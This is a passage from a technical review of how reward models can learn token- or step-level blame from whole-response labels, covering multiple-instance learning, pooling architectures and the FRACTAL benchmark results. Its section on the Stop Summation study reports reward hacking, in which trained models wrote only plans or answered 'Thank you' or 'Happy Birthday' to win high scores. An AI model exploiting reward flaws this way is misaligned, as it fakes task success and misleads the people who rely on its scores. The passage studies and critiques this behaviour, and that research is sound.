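For token blame, it is more realistic to assume that nobody knows how judges combine the parts. Wang and colleagues represent this by a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. Suppose all the items in a bag have the label y, and a classifier sometimes mistakes y for y′, so its predictions for the bag are mixtures of the two. The set is unambiguous if no candidate gives the correct result for every such mixture. If one did, the learner could adopt it and never notice the classifier's mistakes.

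A weighted sum of two digits, αy₁ + βy₂, meets this condition as long as the weights aren't both zero. Adding squares can break it. For example, (y₁ − y₁²) + (y₂ − y₂²) equals 0 for every combination of zeros and ones, so the results can't distinguish a 0 from a 1. The same is true of (y₁ − y₁²) − (y₂ − y₂²).

Their theorem also requires the classifier to recognise every label correctly with at least some minimum probability. Under the one-fault rule, for example, we could swap the labels "fault" and "harmless" and change the rule to "bad unless all parts are faults". Every predicted judgment would stay the same, but every part would have the wrong label. Only an assumption about the parts themselves can rule out this swap.

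In the experiments, classifiers learned to recognise handwritten digits from weighted sums with unknown weights. With 4,000 sums of two digits, the three best methods classified 96% to 98% of single digits correctly, compared with 96% for training on 8,000 individually labelled digits. Two other methods reached only 9% and 40%, even with 10,000 sums. For three digits per sum, the best accuracy was 61%, but it rose to 97% when the classifier was first trained on 16 labelled digits. For four digits, the best results were 51% without labelled digits and 78% with them. When the weights were known, accuracy was above 98% even for sums of ten digits, so not knowing the weights caused much of the difficulty.

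### Order and context

Most of these rules treat a response as an unordered collection of parts, but order matters in text. "Covers water damage" may be true of a warranty, but putting "does not" before it makes the statement false. A later phrase can also change what an earlier one contributes. If a model writes "it costs 28 dollars" and then "sorry, it costs 30", a strict judge may reject the response because it contains a false statement, while another may accept it because the reader ends up with the right price. For the second judge, we could score the error −2 and the correction +2, or score both 0, and the total would be the same.

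We can use data to choose between rules only if we limit how the label of each part depends on its context. If a label can depend on everything before it, any pattern of good and bad responses fits the one-fault rule, because we can call the end-of-text marker a fault after every bad response and nothing else a fault. The sum rule is just as flexible, since potential shaping can move the whole total to the end marker.

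### Learning from totals with a hidden state

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tried such a limit in reinforcement learning. They assume that a judge watching an agent keeps some running information in mind, the hidden state h. After each step, h changes according to what the agent saw (s) and did (a), and the reward for the step can depend on it:

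h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

G = Σ_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})

Here δ is the unknown rule for updating the hidden state, R is the unknown reward for a step, and G is the return, or total reward for the run. Each run is a bag whose instances are its steps. The training data include the exact value of G for each run, which is much more informative than a preference label.

Four of the five tasks took place in a square area where an agent earned rewards by standing in a treasure zone. In *Timer*, the agent lost 1 point per step in the zone for the first 50 steps and gained 1 point per step after that. In *Moving*, the zone drifted from side to side. In *Key*, the agent earned no reward in the zone until it had collected a key, and in *Charger*, it earned more if it had spent time charging. The fifth task, *Lunar Lander*, required a spacecraft to stay on its pad for 50 steps and then take off and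 hover. The models' inputs included the agent's current position, or the lander's position and motion, but not the elapsed time, whether the agent had the key, or how much it had charged.

Early and colleagues compared four network designs. The simplest had no memory and added up separate scores for each step. The other three used an LSTM, a network that carries a hidden state from step to step. The final-state model predicted the return from the last hidden state, and its step rewards were the differences between successive predictions. The step-by-step model produced a reward at each step and added these up. The last design also fed the current step directly to the output layer, so the hidden state only had to represent the past.

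The first number in each cell is the mean squared error for returns, and the second is the error for single-step rewards. The reward errors for *Lunar Lander* are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Model | *Timer* | *Moving* | *Key* | *Charger* | *Lunar Lander* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 130.8; 0.217 | 22.2; 0.068 | 7.76; 0.011 | 7.78; 0.025 | 2.30; 7.48 |
| Final state | 3.15; 101.8 | 13.0; 3.03 | 0.36; 0.010 | 0.69; 0.037 | 0.42; 120.2 |
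| Step by step | 7.31; 0.263 | 11.1; 0.069 | 0.49; 0.002 | 0.63; 0.005 | 1.22; 9.34 |
| Step by step, direct access | 0.61; 0.073 | 5.31; 0.026 | 0.39; 0.001 | 0.13; 0.001 | 0.50; 7.37 |

The last design recovered the step rewards best on every task, so learning from totals can work. But the table also shows that on *Timer*, the final-state model predicted returns about 40 times more accurately than the model with no memory, while its errors for single steps were about 470 times larger. Its training had not constrained its predictions partway through a run. The ordinary reward models that Nikulkov tested halfway through responses had the same weakness.

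The *Lunar Lander* results are also a reason for caution, because the best design cut the error for returns from 2.30 to 0.50 but hardly improved on the memoryless model's step rewards. Many of the networks predicted negative rewards for some steps and offset them with positive rewards that were too high. The true rewards were never negative, and Early and colleagues used this outside knowledge to discourage negative predictions. Even so, only some of the training runs succeeded, and the table covers the five of ten with the lowest reward error. Someone who has only totals can't make that selection, because it requires the true rewards.

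They then trained agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained with the last design came closest to matching agents given the true rewards and hidden states, and outperformed them on *Timer* and *Lunar Lander*. Early and colleagues suggest that some errors in the learned rewards may have helped the agents learn. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the individual rewards are right.

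They also added noise by swapping the labels of up to half the runs. On every measure except the reward error on *Timer*, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the last design did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

One reason these results don't transfer directly to language is the size of the hidden state. Early and colleagues knew in advance that two numbers were enough for it. A judge of an essay might have to remember every claim in the essay, and nobody knows how many numbers that would take.

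The tasks also left less freedom than text does for potential shaping, which must add nothing to the total of a complete run. A run in *Charger* ended after 100 steps, wherever the agent was. A potential function of position and charge alone would therefore need the same value in every state where a run could end, which is nearly every state. Text has an end marker that separates finished responses from unfinished ones, so the potential function can vary across the unfinished ones.

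The labels were also easier to learn from than human preferences. A program calculated them for every run, and they gave exact total rewards. Because all runs in the treasure tasks had the same length, comparisons between runs could not have determined a constant added to every step's reward, but the exact totals did. Early and colleagues say human judgments differ from these labels in form, scarcity and noise, but they tested only the noise.

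### Choosing a rule for token rewards

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared several rules for combining token rewards in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*. Their reward model gives each token in a text a reward between 0 and 1, combines the rewards into a score for the whole text, and learns from rankings of texts. They then used the token rewards to train a language model.

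They objected to sums because positive rewards favour long texts. Forty tokens with a reward of 0.5 add up to 20, while twenty better tokens with a reward of 0.8 add up to only 16. Besides sums and averages, they tried a soft maximum,

β log Σ_t exp(r_t / β)

and a soft minimum, which replaces β with −β. Here r_t is the reward of token t. For small β these approach the true maximum and minimum (apart from a scaling factor shared by all the texts in a ranking). The reasoning was that a single key token might make a prompt effective, whereas a few keywords don't make a good summary.

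The first three columns show how accurately another language model classified texts when given a five-token prompt generated by the method. The last two show ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely summaries of news articles matched reference summaries.

| Rule | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 38.17 | 26.33 |
| Sum | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 37.93 | 25.90 |
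| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 38.01 | 26.30 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 37.26 | 25.58 |

All prompts had the same length, so averages and sums were equivalent on the prompt tasks. The differences between rules on these tasks were small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points). For summaries, the average scored highest. It beat the soft maximum by margins well above the variation between runs, but its lead over the soft minimum on XSum was too small to be meaningful.

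Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the rule should suit the task, but their experiments hardly tested a maximum or minimum, because they used β = 2, which is large for rewards between 0 and 1. If one of five tokens goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0, the true maximum rises by 1, the average by 0.2 and the soft maximum by 0.24. The soft versions therefore behaved much like averages, except that they also depended on length. Doubling a text's length without changing its mix of token rewards raises the soft maximum by 1.39 and lowers the soft minimum by the same amount, whereas the average can never change by more than 1. The poor summaries under the soft maximum could be due to this length effect rather than a lack of decisive keywords.

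The rankings in these experiments came from automatic measures, and Yang and colleagues evaluated the finished prompts and summaries. Token rewards helped with training. Replacing them with one reward for the whole text removed most of the method's advantage over earlier methods. But the scores in the table can't show which rule assigned rewards to the right tokens.

### Adding up steps or taking the worst

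The rule for combining scores affects what a language model learns, even when we know the score of every part. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions, so they didn't have to recover step scores from whole-response labels. They then used it to train language models under two rules. Under the usual sum rule, a step's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards. Under their minimum rule, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its credit, and later steps get zero.

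The rewards in this example are invented.

| Step | Reward | Credit, sum form | Credit, minimum form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a plan | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Set up the equation | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Make an arithmetic mistake | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| State the answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the sum form, the plan gets the most credit even though the solution fails, so the model learns to write more plans. The minimum form discourages the whole path to the mistake. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation to the minimum and subtracted a baseline from the credit.

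The choice between the sum and minimum forms strongly affected reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. With the sum form, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. One reported failure is a model that only writes about how to approach the problem and never solves it. With the minimum form, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the best model scored 49.3, but reward hacking still appeared at about step 270.

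This is good evidence against summing step rewards in this kind of training. It is weaker evidence that a solution is only as good as its worst step, because the minimum form also keeps the credit within the range of a single reward, while sums grow with the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues mention both advantages, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

In the later form of hacking, models learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the reward model scored these highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model reading from left to right, so that it can't detect that no solution will follow. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because a response with no mathematics has no mathematical mistakes. The several-concepts rule would reject it for lacking a solution. Cheng and colleagues instead checked the final answers to a tenth of the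 training problems, which kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3.

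## What the reward model's architecture allows

The aggregation rules discussed so far are assumptions about how a judge combines the parts of a response. A reward model's network also combines parts, often by a rule that was not meant to describe the judge. The network's design affects whether the model has separate token scores and which parts of the text can influence each score.

### Scoring before or after pooling

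A neural network represents each instance by a list of numbers, its embedding. To score a whole bag, the network has to combine, or pool, the instances. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) distinguishes networks that score each instance and then pool the scores from networks that pool the embeddings and then score the result. Either kind can use attention, where the network computes a weight for each instance.

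Let zᵢ be the embedding of instance i, and let ψ be the function that turns an embedding into a score. The attention weights are

aᵢ = exp(ω(zᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(ω(zⱼ))

where ω is another learned function. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, compare five designs. The last column gives their verdict on whether each design can learn about instances from bag labels.

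| Design | Score of the bag | Can it learn about instances? |
|---|---|---|
| Instance pooling | max ψ(zᵢ), or (1/n) Σ ψ(zᵢ) | Only if instances are independent |
| Embedding pooling | ψ((1/n) Σ zᵢ) | No |
| Attention pooling | ψ(Σ aᵢ zᵢ) | No |
| Additive pooling | Σ ψ(aᵢ zᵢ) | No |
| Conjunctive pooling | Σ aᵢ ψ(zᵢ) | Yes |

With instance or conjunctive pooling, ψ(zᵢ) is a score for instance i, and the model combines these scores to get the bag's score. Embedding pooling combines the embeddings first and applies ψ to the result, so it never computes instance scores. Suppose each embedding is a single number, a bag contains 0 and 2, and ψ(z) = (z − 1)². Averaging the embeddings gives 1, so the bag's score is 0, although either instance alone would score 1. We can still apply ψ to one instance at a time, but training on bags gives us no reason to trust the result.

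This difference depends on ψ being nonlinear. If ψ is a weighted sum plus a constant, then ψ(Σ aᵢ zᵢ) equals Σ aᵢ ψ(zᵢ), because the attention weights add up to 1. Attention pooling and conjunctive pooling are the same function in that case.

An ordinary reward model might seem to benefit from this, since its scoring layer is usually linear:

r = w · hₙ + b

Here hₙ is the final embedding of the last token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. But the pooling happens earlier. Language models are transformers, networks in which every layer uses attention to mix information between tokens. Leaving out some details, a layer updates the last token's embedding in two steps:

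m = hₙ + Σⱼ αⱼ U hⱼ

new hₙ = m + F(m)

The αⱼ are attention weights over the tokens, U is a learned matrix, and F is a small nonlinear network. Each of a large model's dozens of layers pools embeddings and then applies a nonlinear function to the result. The final linear layer computes the reward from a single embedding that represents the whole response, so an ordinary reward model pools embeddings first and scores afterwards.

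### Jang and Kwon's condition

Jang and Kwon start from a network that can already learn to label bags, and ask when it also learns to label instances. In their terms, it learns if its risk (expected loss) very probably comes close to the lowest risk that its family of functions can reach. Their condition is that the lowest bag risk splits into the lowest instance risks:

min R_bag = Σᵢ αᵢ min Rᵢ

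The weights αᵢ add up to 1. For independent instances, the paper uses an unweighted sum. It also requires each instance's score to depend only on that instance's features. According to its proof, attention and additive pooling fail this requirement because they multiply the embeddings by the weights before scoring, which brings in information about the rest of the bag. Conjunctive pooling applies the weights after scoring.

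The experiment testing the theory used bags of ten randomly chosen handwritten digits. A bag got label 1 if it contained a 3 and a 5, label 2 if it contained a 1 but no 7, label 3 if it contained a 1 and a 7, and otherwise label 0. The table gives the AUC, the ranking measure Doran and Ray also used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Pooling | AUC for bags | AUC for instances |
|---|---|---|---|
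| Attention MIL | Attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Loss-Attention | Attention | 0.957 | 0.795 |
| SA-AbMILP | Attention, after mixing instances | 0.955 | 0.546 |
| TransMIL | Attention, in a transformer | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive MIL | Additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive MIL | Conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

The transformer was the best model at ranking bags and the worst at ranking instances. Conjunctive pooling did about equally well at both. Instance pooling without attention did poorly even on bags. Its three versions had F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms) of 0.23 to 0.36, compared with 0.75 for conjunctive pooling.

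The experiment is more convincing than the theory behind it. Jang and Kwon define the risk for instance i as

Rᵢ = E[ℓ(hᵢ(xᵢ), y)]

where ℓ is the loss, hᵢ is the function that labels the instance, and y is the label of the bag. A function that minimises this risk predicts the bag's label from one instance. For text, with squared error, that means estimating c(x), the chance that a response containing token x is faulty. As Doran and Ray showed, that can be enough to rank faults above harmless tokens, but it gives the invented citation and the phrase "a landmark study found" the same score if they always occur together. If the model must answer yes or no, the result can be worse. A harmless phrase that appears in faulty responses 80% of the time has the lowest risk when the model calls it a fault.

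In their proof for instance pooling, Jang and Kwon replace the bag's label with the instance's own label partway through. Using the true instance labels from the start would not repair the argument. Suppose every bag has two independently drawn instances, the first always positive and the second always negative. The lowest possible risk is zero for the bag and for each instance, so the condition holds as 0 = 0 + 0. But a model that labels every instance positive also has zero bag risk, and it gets every second instance wrong. The condition relates only the lowest possible risks, so it does not guarantee that a function minimising the bag risk also minimises the instance risks, which token blame requires.

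This problem didn't arise with their digits because any digit could appear with any other, so a digit that was irrelevant to a label also appeared in many bags without that label. Words in a language model's responses don't combine this freely.

### Learning from what is missing

Under the standard rule, a bag is positive because of an instance it contains, never because one is missing. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, designed synthetic datasets that expose networks which learn to predict a positive label from what is missing.

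In Raff and Holt's presence test, each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Most instances are background noise with values around 0. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, whose values are either more spread out or centred on 1. Raff and Holt then added a "poison" instance, with values near −10, to every negative training bag. Two rules now fit the training data perfectly: the standard rule, "positive if a positive instance is present", and "positive if the poison is absent", which is easier to learn. For the test data, they took the poison out of the negative bags and put it into the positive ones. This doesn't affect a model that follows the standard rule, but a model that relies on the absence of the poison ranks the bags backwards. Raff and Holt count a model as failing if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

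Two more tests use a threshold rule, under which a positive bag needs at least one instance of each of two kinds. One adds poison in the same way. The other checks whether a model merely counts these instances. In training, negative bags contain one or two instances of a single kind, and positive bags contain one or two of each kind, so positive bags have more of them on average. In testing, negative bags contain 35 to 40 instances of a single kind.

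The first number in each cell is the training AUC and the second is the test AUC.

| Model | How it combines instances | Presence | Threshold with poison | Threshold with changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Maximum of instance scores | 0.998; 1.000 | 0.999; 0.000 | 0.744; 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | Instance scores | 0.999; 1.000 | 0.745; 0.500 | 0.752; 0.602 |
| MI-Net | Embeddings | 1.000; 0.000 | 0.807; 0.827 | 0.992; 1.000 |
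| MIL-Pooling | Attention on embeddings | 1.000; 0.000 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.999; 0.477 |
| Tran-MIL | Transformer | 1.000; 0.000 | 0.949; 0.000 | 0.998; 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | Graph network | 1.000; 0.000 | 0.997; 0.678 | 0.995; 0.000 |
| Hopfield | Attention-based memory | 0.495; 0.488 | 0.540; 0.503 | 0.493; 0.515 |

Four widely used designs learned the presence training data perfectly but got every test bag wrong. The Hopfield network hardly learned anything, so its results aren't informative. The two networks built on instance scores passed. mi-Net's zero on the poisoned threshold test has a different cause, since its result stayed the same when Raff and Holt removed the poison from the test data. They attribute the zero to overfitting, and mi-Net was never designed to require two kinds of instance.

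Passing proves little, because an older method that gives every instance its bag's label, without trying to follow the standard rule, passed the presence test with an AUC of 0.998. Failures are more informative, and Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, trace them to a shared design choice, an unconstrained nonlinear layer after pooling. They suspect that many newer models have the same flaw, though they didn't inspect each one closely. An ordinary reward model has such a layer after every round of attention.

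For a reward model, the poison could be a disclaimer such as "ask your doctor". Suppose every good medical answer in the training data includes this phrase, while every bad one omits it and gives a wrong dose. The reward model can fit these labels by learning to recognise wrong doses or, more easily, by treating a missing disclaimer as a fault. If it learns the disclaimer rule, it will reject a correct answer without the phrase and accept a dangerous one that includes it.

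Some judges require a disclaimer, and an architecture that can't represent the disclaimer rule would be wrong about them. But the labels in this example are consistent with both kinds of judge, so which rule the model learns depends on which is easier for its network to fit.

Scoring an answer by its worst part, max(b₁, …, bₙ), prevents the error if each part's badness bᵢ depends only on that part. Adding another part can never lower the maximum, so a disclaimer can't make up for a wrong dose. Summing or averaging the scores doesn't prevent the error, because the model can score "ask your doctor" as very good and everything else as slightly bad. An answer can then lose because it lacks that phrase.

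### How evidence leaks between tokens

In a transformer, even taking the maximum over tokens doesn't prevent misplaced blame, because a token's embedding contains information about other tokens. The end-of-text marker can again receive all the blame, this time whenever no disclaimer came before it. We can call this context leakage, meaning that one token's score may be based on evidence from another.

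How far evidence can leak depends on which tokens the network can use when it scores each token. Most reward models start from a language model that processes text from left to right, so each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "25% of 40 is 12, so it costs 28 dollars", the penalty for "12" may appear at "12" or at any later token, such as "dollars". It can't appear at "25%", although the score there may already be low if the model that wrote the response often gets percentages wrong.

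Other networks process the whole response before scoring any token, so they can attach the penalty for "28" to "25%" or to any other word. They can also use later text. If the response later says "sorry, it costs 30", a whole-response model can avoid penalizing "28", whereas a prefix-only model has already scored it and can only add credit at the correction.

In the earlier example with two token types and responses of three tokens, a prefix-only model had 6 free numbers. A model that uses the whole response can give each of the 8 responses its own three scores. That makes 24 scores for 8 totals, so 16 numbers are free.

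Jang and Kwon conclude that networks of both kinds can't learn about instances, because an instance's score then depends on more than its own features. They tested this on synthetic time series with known relevant time points, using a conjunctive model with and without a recurrent network, which carries information from one time point to the next. They measured how well the model ranked the relevant points, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The result was 0.676 without the recurrent network, 0.523 when they used it only for the instance scores, and 0.714 when they used it only for the attention weights. They recommend letting context affect the attention weights but not the instance scores.

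That advice is hard to apply to text, because "12" isn't right or wrong without its context. Nor does it make the scores identifiable. Suppose the attention weights can depend on the whole response, and every response contains a full stop and an end marker. Give the full stop a badness of 0 and the marker a badness of 1, always. If the response's badness is B, the network can put a weight of B on the marker and 1 − B on the full stop, with almost nothing on the other tokens. The pooled score is

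B · 1 + (1 − B) · 0 = B

so the model fits any set of judgments, even though its instance scores contain no information about faults.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran into context leakage while training a model to find errors in mathematical solutions, using labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. They treated each prefix of a solution as an instance, positive if it already contained an error. The last prefix is the entire solution, so it is enough to determine the label. When they pooled the scores by taking their maximum, the network soon learned to use only the last prefix. In wrong solutions, its predicted chance of an error stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped.

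They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high predictions:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the predicted chance that the prefix ending at step t contains an error. The formula approaches the maximum as α shrinks and the ordinary average as α grows. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, and α is 0.2. A model that flags only the last prefix gets p̂ = 0.943. One that correctly flags every prefix from step 4 on gets 0.997, so its loss is lower. With the maximum, both models would get 1 and have the same loss, so training would not favor the correct labels.

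Flagging the first three prefixes as well would raise p̂ to 1. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues assume that, for any set of correct prefixes, a solution with errors is at most M times as likely as a correct solution to contain one of them. This is close to Doran and Ray's condition that harmless instances must sometimes occur in negative bags, with 1/(M + 1) in place of γ. Under their assumption, Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough α, only the true labels minimize the expected loss, ignoring prefixes that never occur. The assumption fails for every M on a problem that the language model never solves.

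The theorem's proof needs α to be below 0.5, but the main experiments used α = 1. At that value, if the only error in a ten-step solution is in the last step, labelling every step correctly gives p̂ = 0.23, and the model can reduce its loss on that solution by flagging correct steps. Jia and colleagues chose α using solutions with marked errors, because whole-solution labels can't show which setting locates errors best. In a separate comparison on 30,000 solutions, their pooling with α = 0.2 found first errors better than embedding, attention, conjunctive or average instance pooling. So conjunctive pooling isn't the best choice everywhere, though it did well with digits.

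### Why attention weights are not blame

The network computes an attention weight for every token, which determines how much of the token's embedding goes into the mixture. The token's effect on the score also depends on what the embedding contains, so the weight alone doesn't measure the token's blame.

Suppose the scoring layer is linear and only two tokens have any weight. "Dollars" has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0, while "12" has a weight of 0.4 and a score of −10. The response scores −4, all of it due to "12", although "dollars" has the larger weight. Another network might give "12" a weight of 0.8 and a score of −5. The total would be the same, so no judgment of this response could distinguish the two networks, even though the second gives the faulty token twice the weight.

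Multiplying each weight by its score explains the total better, but it still doesn't show what removing a token would do. If we delete "dollars" in the first network, the weight of "12" rises to 1 and the response's score drops to −10. "Dollars" contributed nothing to the total itself, but its weight reduced the effect of "12". The weights also add up to 1 even in a flawless response, so some token always has the highest weight. A missing disclaimer can't have any weight, because only tokens in the response are weighted.

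Training doesn't reliably move the weights towards faults either. In *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) derived how training changes the weights in attention pooling. It pushes an instance's weight up if the network's current scores for that instance favour the bag's label more strongly than its scores for the whole bag do. A harmless phrase in a faulty response can therefore gain weight because the network mistakes it for a fault.

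Du and colleagues also point out that embeddings keep changing during training, so an update meant to raise a key instance's weight may raise another instance's weight instead. They trained an attention model on bags of photographs from 100 classes, starting from an image network pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Early in training, the model recognised single photographs better than chance, but after 20 passes through the data its accuracy had fallen to chance.

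In a large reward model, attention weights are even harder to interpret, because each layer attends to embeddings that earlier layers have already mixed. A high weight on "dollars" in the last layer may mean that its embedding contains information about "12". The token scores in conjunctive pooling can also be unreliable, because training hardly corrects the score of a token with a low attention weight, even if that score is badly wrong. If the weight is 0.001, changing the token's score by 1 changes the response's score by only 0.001.

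## Tests against known sentence and step labels

Researchers can check recovered scores using responses whose sentences or steps already have labels. They train only on labels for whole responses, then compare the resulting scores with the sentence or step labels. *FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of this kind on text, with six datasets. With yes-or-no labels for whole texts, its method sometimes ranked sentences nearly as well as a model trained on sentence labels. On the only dataset with preference labels, it did no better than a simple measure of text similarity.

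### How FRACTAL works

In FRACTAL, the instances are sentences or solution steps. A network predicts each sentence's label from that sentence, the question and any source text. It trains with the bag loss, using an aggregation rule chosen for each dataset. Because the network's input excludes the other sentences, its prediction for one sentence can't use evidence from another, but it also can't detect whether a step follows from the previous one.

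Preference labels need a different loss. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average sentence scores of two responses, each between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that judges prefer the second response is

m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log m as the reward, so the unknown constant in each prompt's rewards becomes an unknown factor multiplying m. Averages of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, give the same prediction as 0.4 and 0.8. A ranking that mixes sentences from several questions can therefore be wrong even if the ranking within each question is right.

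Makhija and colleagues found the bag loss too weak by itself and added two hints, which they call priors. One pulls a sentence's score towards its similarity to the question or source text, (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The other concerns pairs of sentences. It treats p = (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two embeddings, as the chance that both sentences have the same label. If a and b are the predictions for the two sentences, the penalty is

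|p − ab| · |p − (1 − a)(1 − b)|

When p is 1, the penalty is zero if both predictions are 1 or both are 0. But when p is 0, the penalty is zero for every combination of zeros and ones. The formula therefore encourages similar predictions for very similar sentences, but doesn't encourage different predictions for very different ones.

The last stage is pseudo-labelling, in which the trained model labels its own training sentences and a new model is trained on those labels. The pseudo-labels have to agree with the response's known label. Under the minimum rule, every sentence of a good response is labelled good. In a bad response, the model's labels stand unless they are all good, in which case the sentence with the lowest predicted chance of being good is relabelled bad. If the predicted chances are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, that is the second sentence. This stage requires a label for each response,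 which preferences don't provide, so Makhija and colleagues skipped it for the preference dataset.

| Dataset | Label for the whole text | Assumed rule | Known labels for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Feedback | Which of two answers is better | Average | People marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent segments |
| FiRA | Relevance of a paragraph, from 0 to 4 | Maximum | People rated the relevance of each word |
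| MultiSpanQA | Whether a passage contains an answer | Maximum | Annotators marked the answers |
| AquaMuSe | Whether the sources support a summary | Minimum | Language models altered some sentences |
| WikiCatSum | Whether the sources support a summary | Minimum | Language models altered some sentences |
| PRM800K | Whether a mathematical solution is correct | Minimum | People judged each step |

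The training sets had between 3,000 and 98,000 whole-text labels. For comparison, a supervised model with the same architecture learned directly from the sentence or step labels, which were roughly four to ten times as numerous.

### Measuring recovery from chance

Five of the datasets have yes-or-no labels for the parts, so Makhija and colleagues could report the AUC for ranking the parts. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

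| Dataset | Supervised | Text similarity | Bag loss | FRACTAL | FRACTAL ÷ supervised | Recovery above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AquaMuSe | 0.878 | 0.632 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 93% | 83% |
| MultiSpanQA | 0.734 | 0.455 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 94% | 80% |
| PRM800K | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 91% | 61% |
| WikiCatSum | 0.831 | 0.408 | 0.478 | 0.643 | 77% | 43% |
| QA-Feedback | 0.652 | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.537 | 82% | 24% |

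The paper's abstract says that FRACTAL reaches up to 93% of supervised performance, which refers to the simple ratio. That ratio is flattering because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. On QA-Feedback, a model that guessed at random would reach 0.5/0.652, or 77% of supervised performance. A better measure of recovery is

(AUC − 0.5) / (supervised AUC − 0.5)

On QA-Feedback, recovery is 0.037/0.152, or 24%, compared with 82% by the simple ratio. The bag loss without hints recovers only 7%. On PRM800K, the bag loss recovers 41% and FRACTAL recovers 61%.

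Ratios of accuracy are even more misleading when most instances have the same label. On MultiSpanQA, the similarity measure found none of the sentences that contained answers, yet its accuracy was 85.1%, which is 98% of the supervised model's 87.2%. FRACTAL's accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.3%.

On FiRA, where the labels run from 0 to 4, the average error was 0.304 with the bag loss, 0.293 with FRACTAL and 0.283 with supervised training. There is no published chance-level error to compare these with.

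Recovery above chance magnifies noise when the supervised model is barely better than guessing. In the published results on PRM800K, FRACTAL's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.014 between runs, which corresponds to 9 percentage points of recovery. The first version of the paper (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used only 1,000 training solutions and 100 test solutions from this dataset. FRACTAL's AUC was 0.597 and the supervised model's was 0.613, a recovery of 86%, but this figure was unreliable because FRACTAL's standard deviation was 0.093. The published version used 98,000 training solutions. FRACTAL's AUC hardly changed, but the supervised model's rose to 0.652, so recovery fell to 61%.

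How much the hints help on WikiCatSum depends on the mix of good and bad summaries in the training data. In the main experiment, which used equal numbers of each, the bag loss alone was worse than guessing, and the hints seemed to help more than on any other dataset. When the share of good summaries was 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%, the bag loss scored between 0.563 and 0.617, and adding the similarity hint raised this by only 0.012 to 0.063. An existing 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether one text supports another scored 0.639 on WikiCatSum and 0.793 on AquaMuSe without any training on these datasets, only slightly below FRACTAL's 0.643 and 0.815.

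### Why preferences did so badly

On QA-Feedback, FRACTAL outscored text similarity by 0.002, less than the standard deviation of 0.003 between runs. FRACTAL also received that similarity as a hint. The preference labels therefore added no measurable improvement over text similarity, which can be calculated without them.

This doesn't establish that preferences are less informative than yes-or-no labels, because QA-Feedback and PRM800K also differ in task, aggregation rule and number of training labels (14,000 texts against 98,000). A cleaner test would turn the PRM800K labels into comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions and train the same network on them.

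The known labels in QA-Feedback may also not cover the faults that decided the preferences. Judges compared whole answers, but the test uses only the labels for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The original annotators had separate categories for untruthful and incomplete answers. If an answer with a repetitive sentence wins because its rival contains a false one, the test will count it as a mistake when a model correctly assigns blame to the false sentence.

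The models also barely learned to predict the preferences. In an appendix, the bag-loss model picked the preferred answer in 54.6% of pairs, and adding the similarity hint raised this to 57.4%, where chance is 50%. The identifiability results concern models that predict preferences well but may still assign blame to the wrong parts. The models tested here predicted preferences poorly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether better models would recover the right sentences.

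The supervised ceiling is also low. Trained directly on human labels for 663,000 steps, the network ranked a random correct step above a random incorrect one only 65% of the time. It was a small network, with 73,728 parameters, that scored the Sentence-T5 embedding of each step without the steps before it. A step such as "so x = 12" may be impossible to judge without that context. A stronger network might improve both the supervised and the recovered scores, but not necessarily by the same amount.

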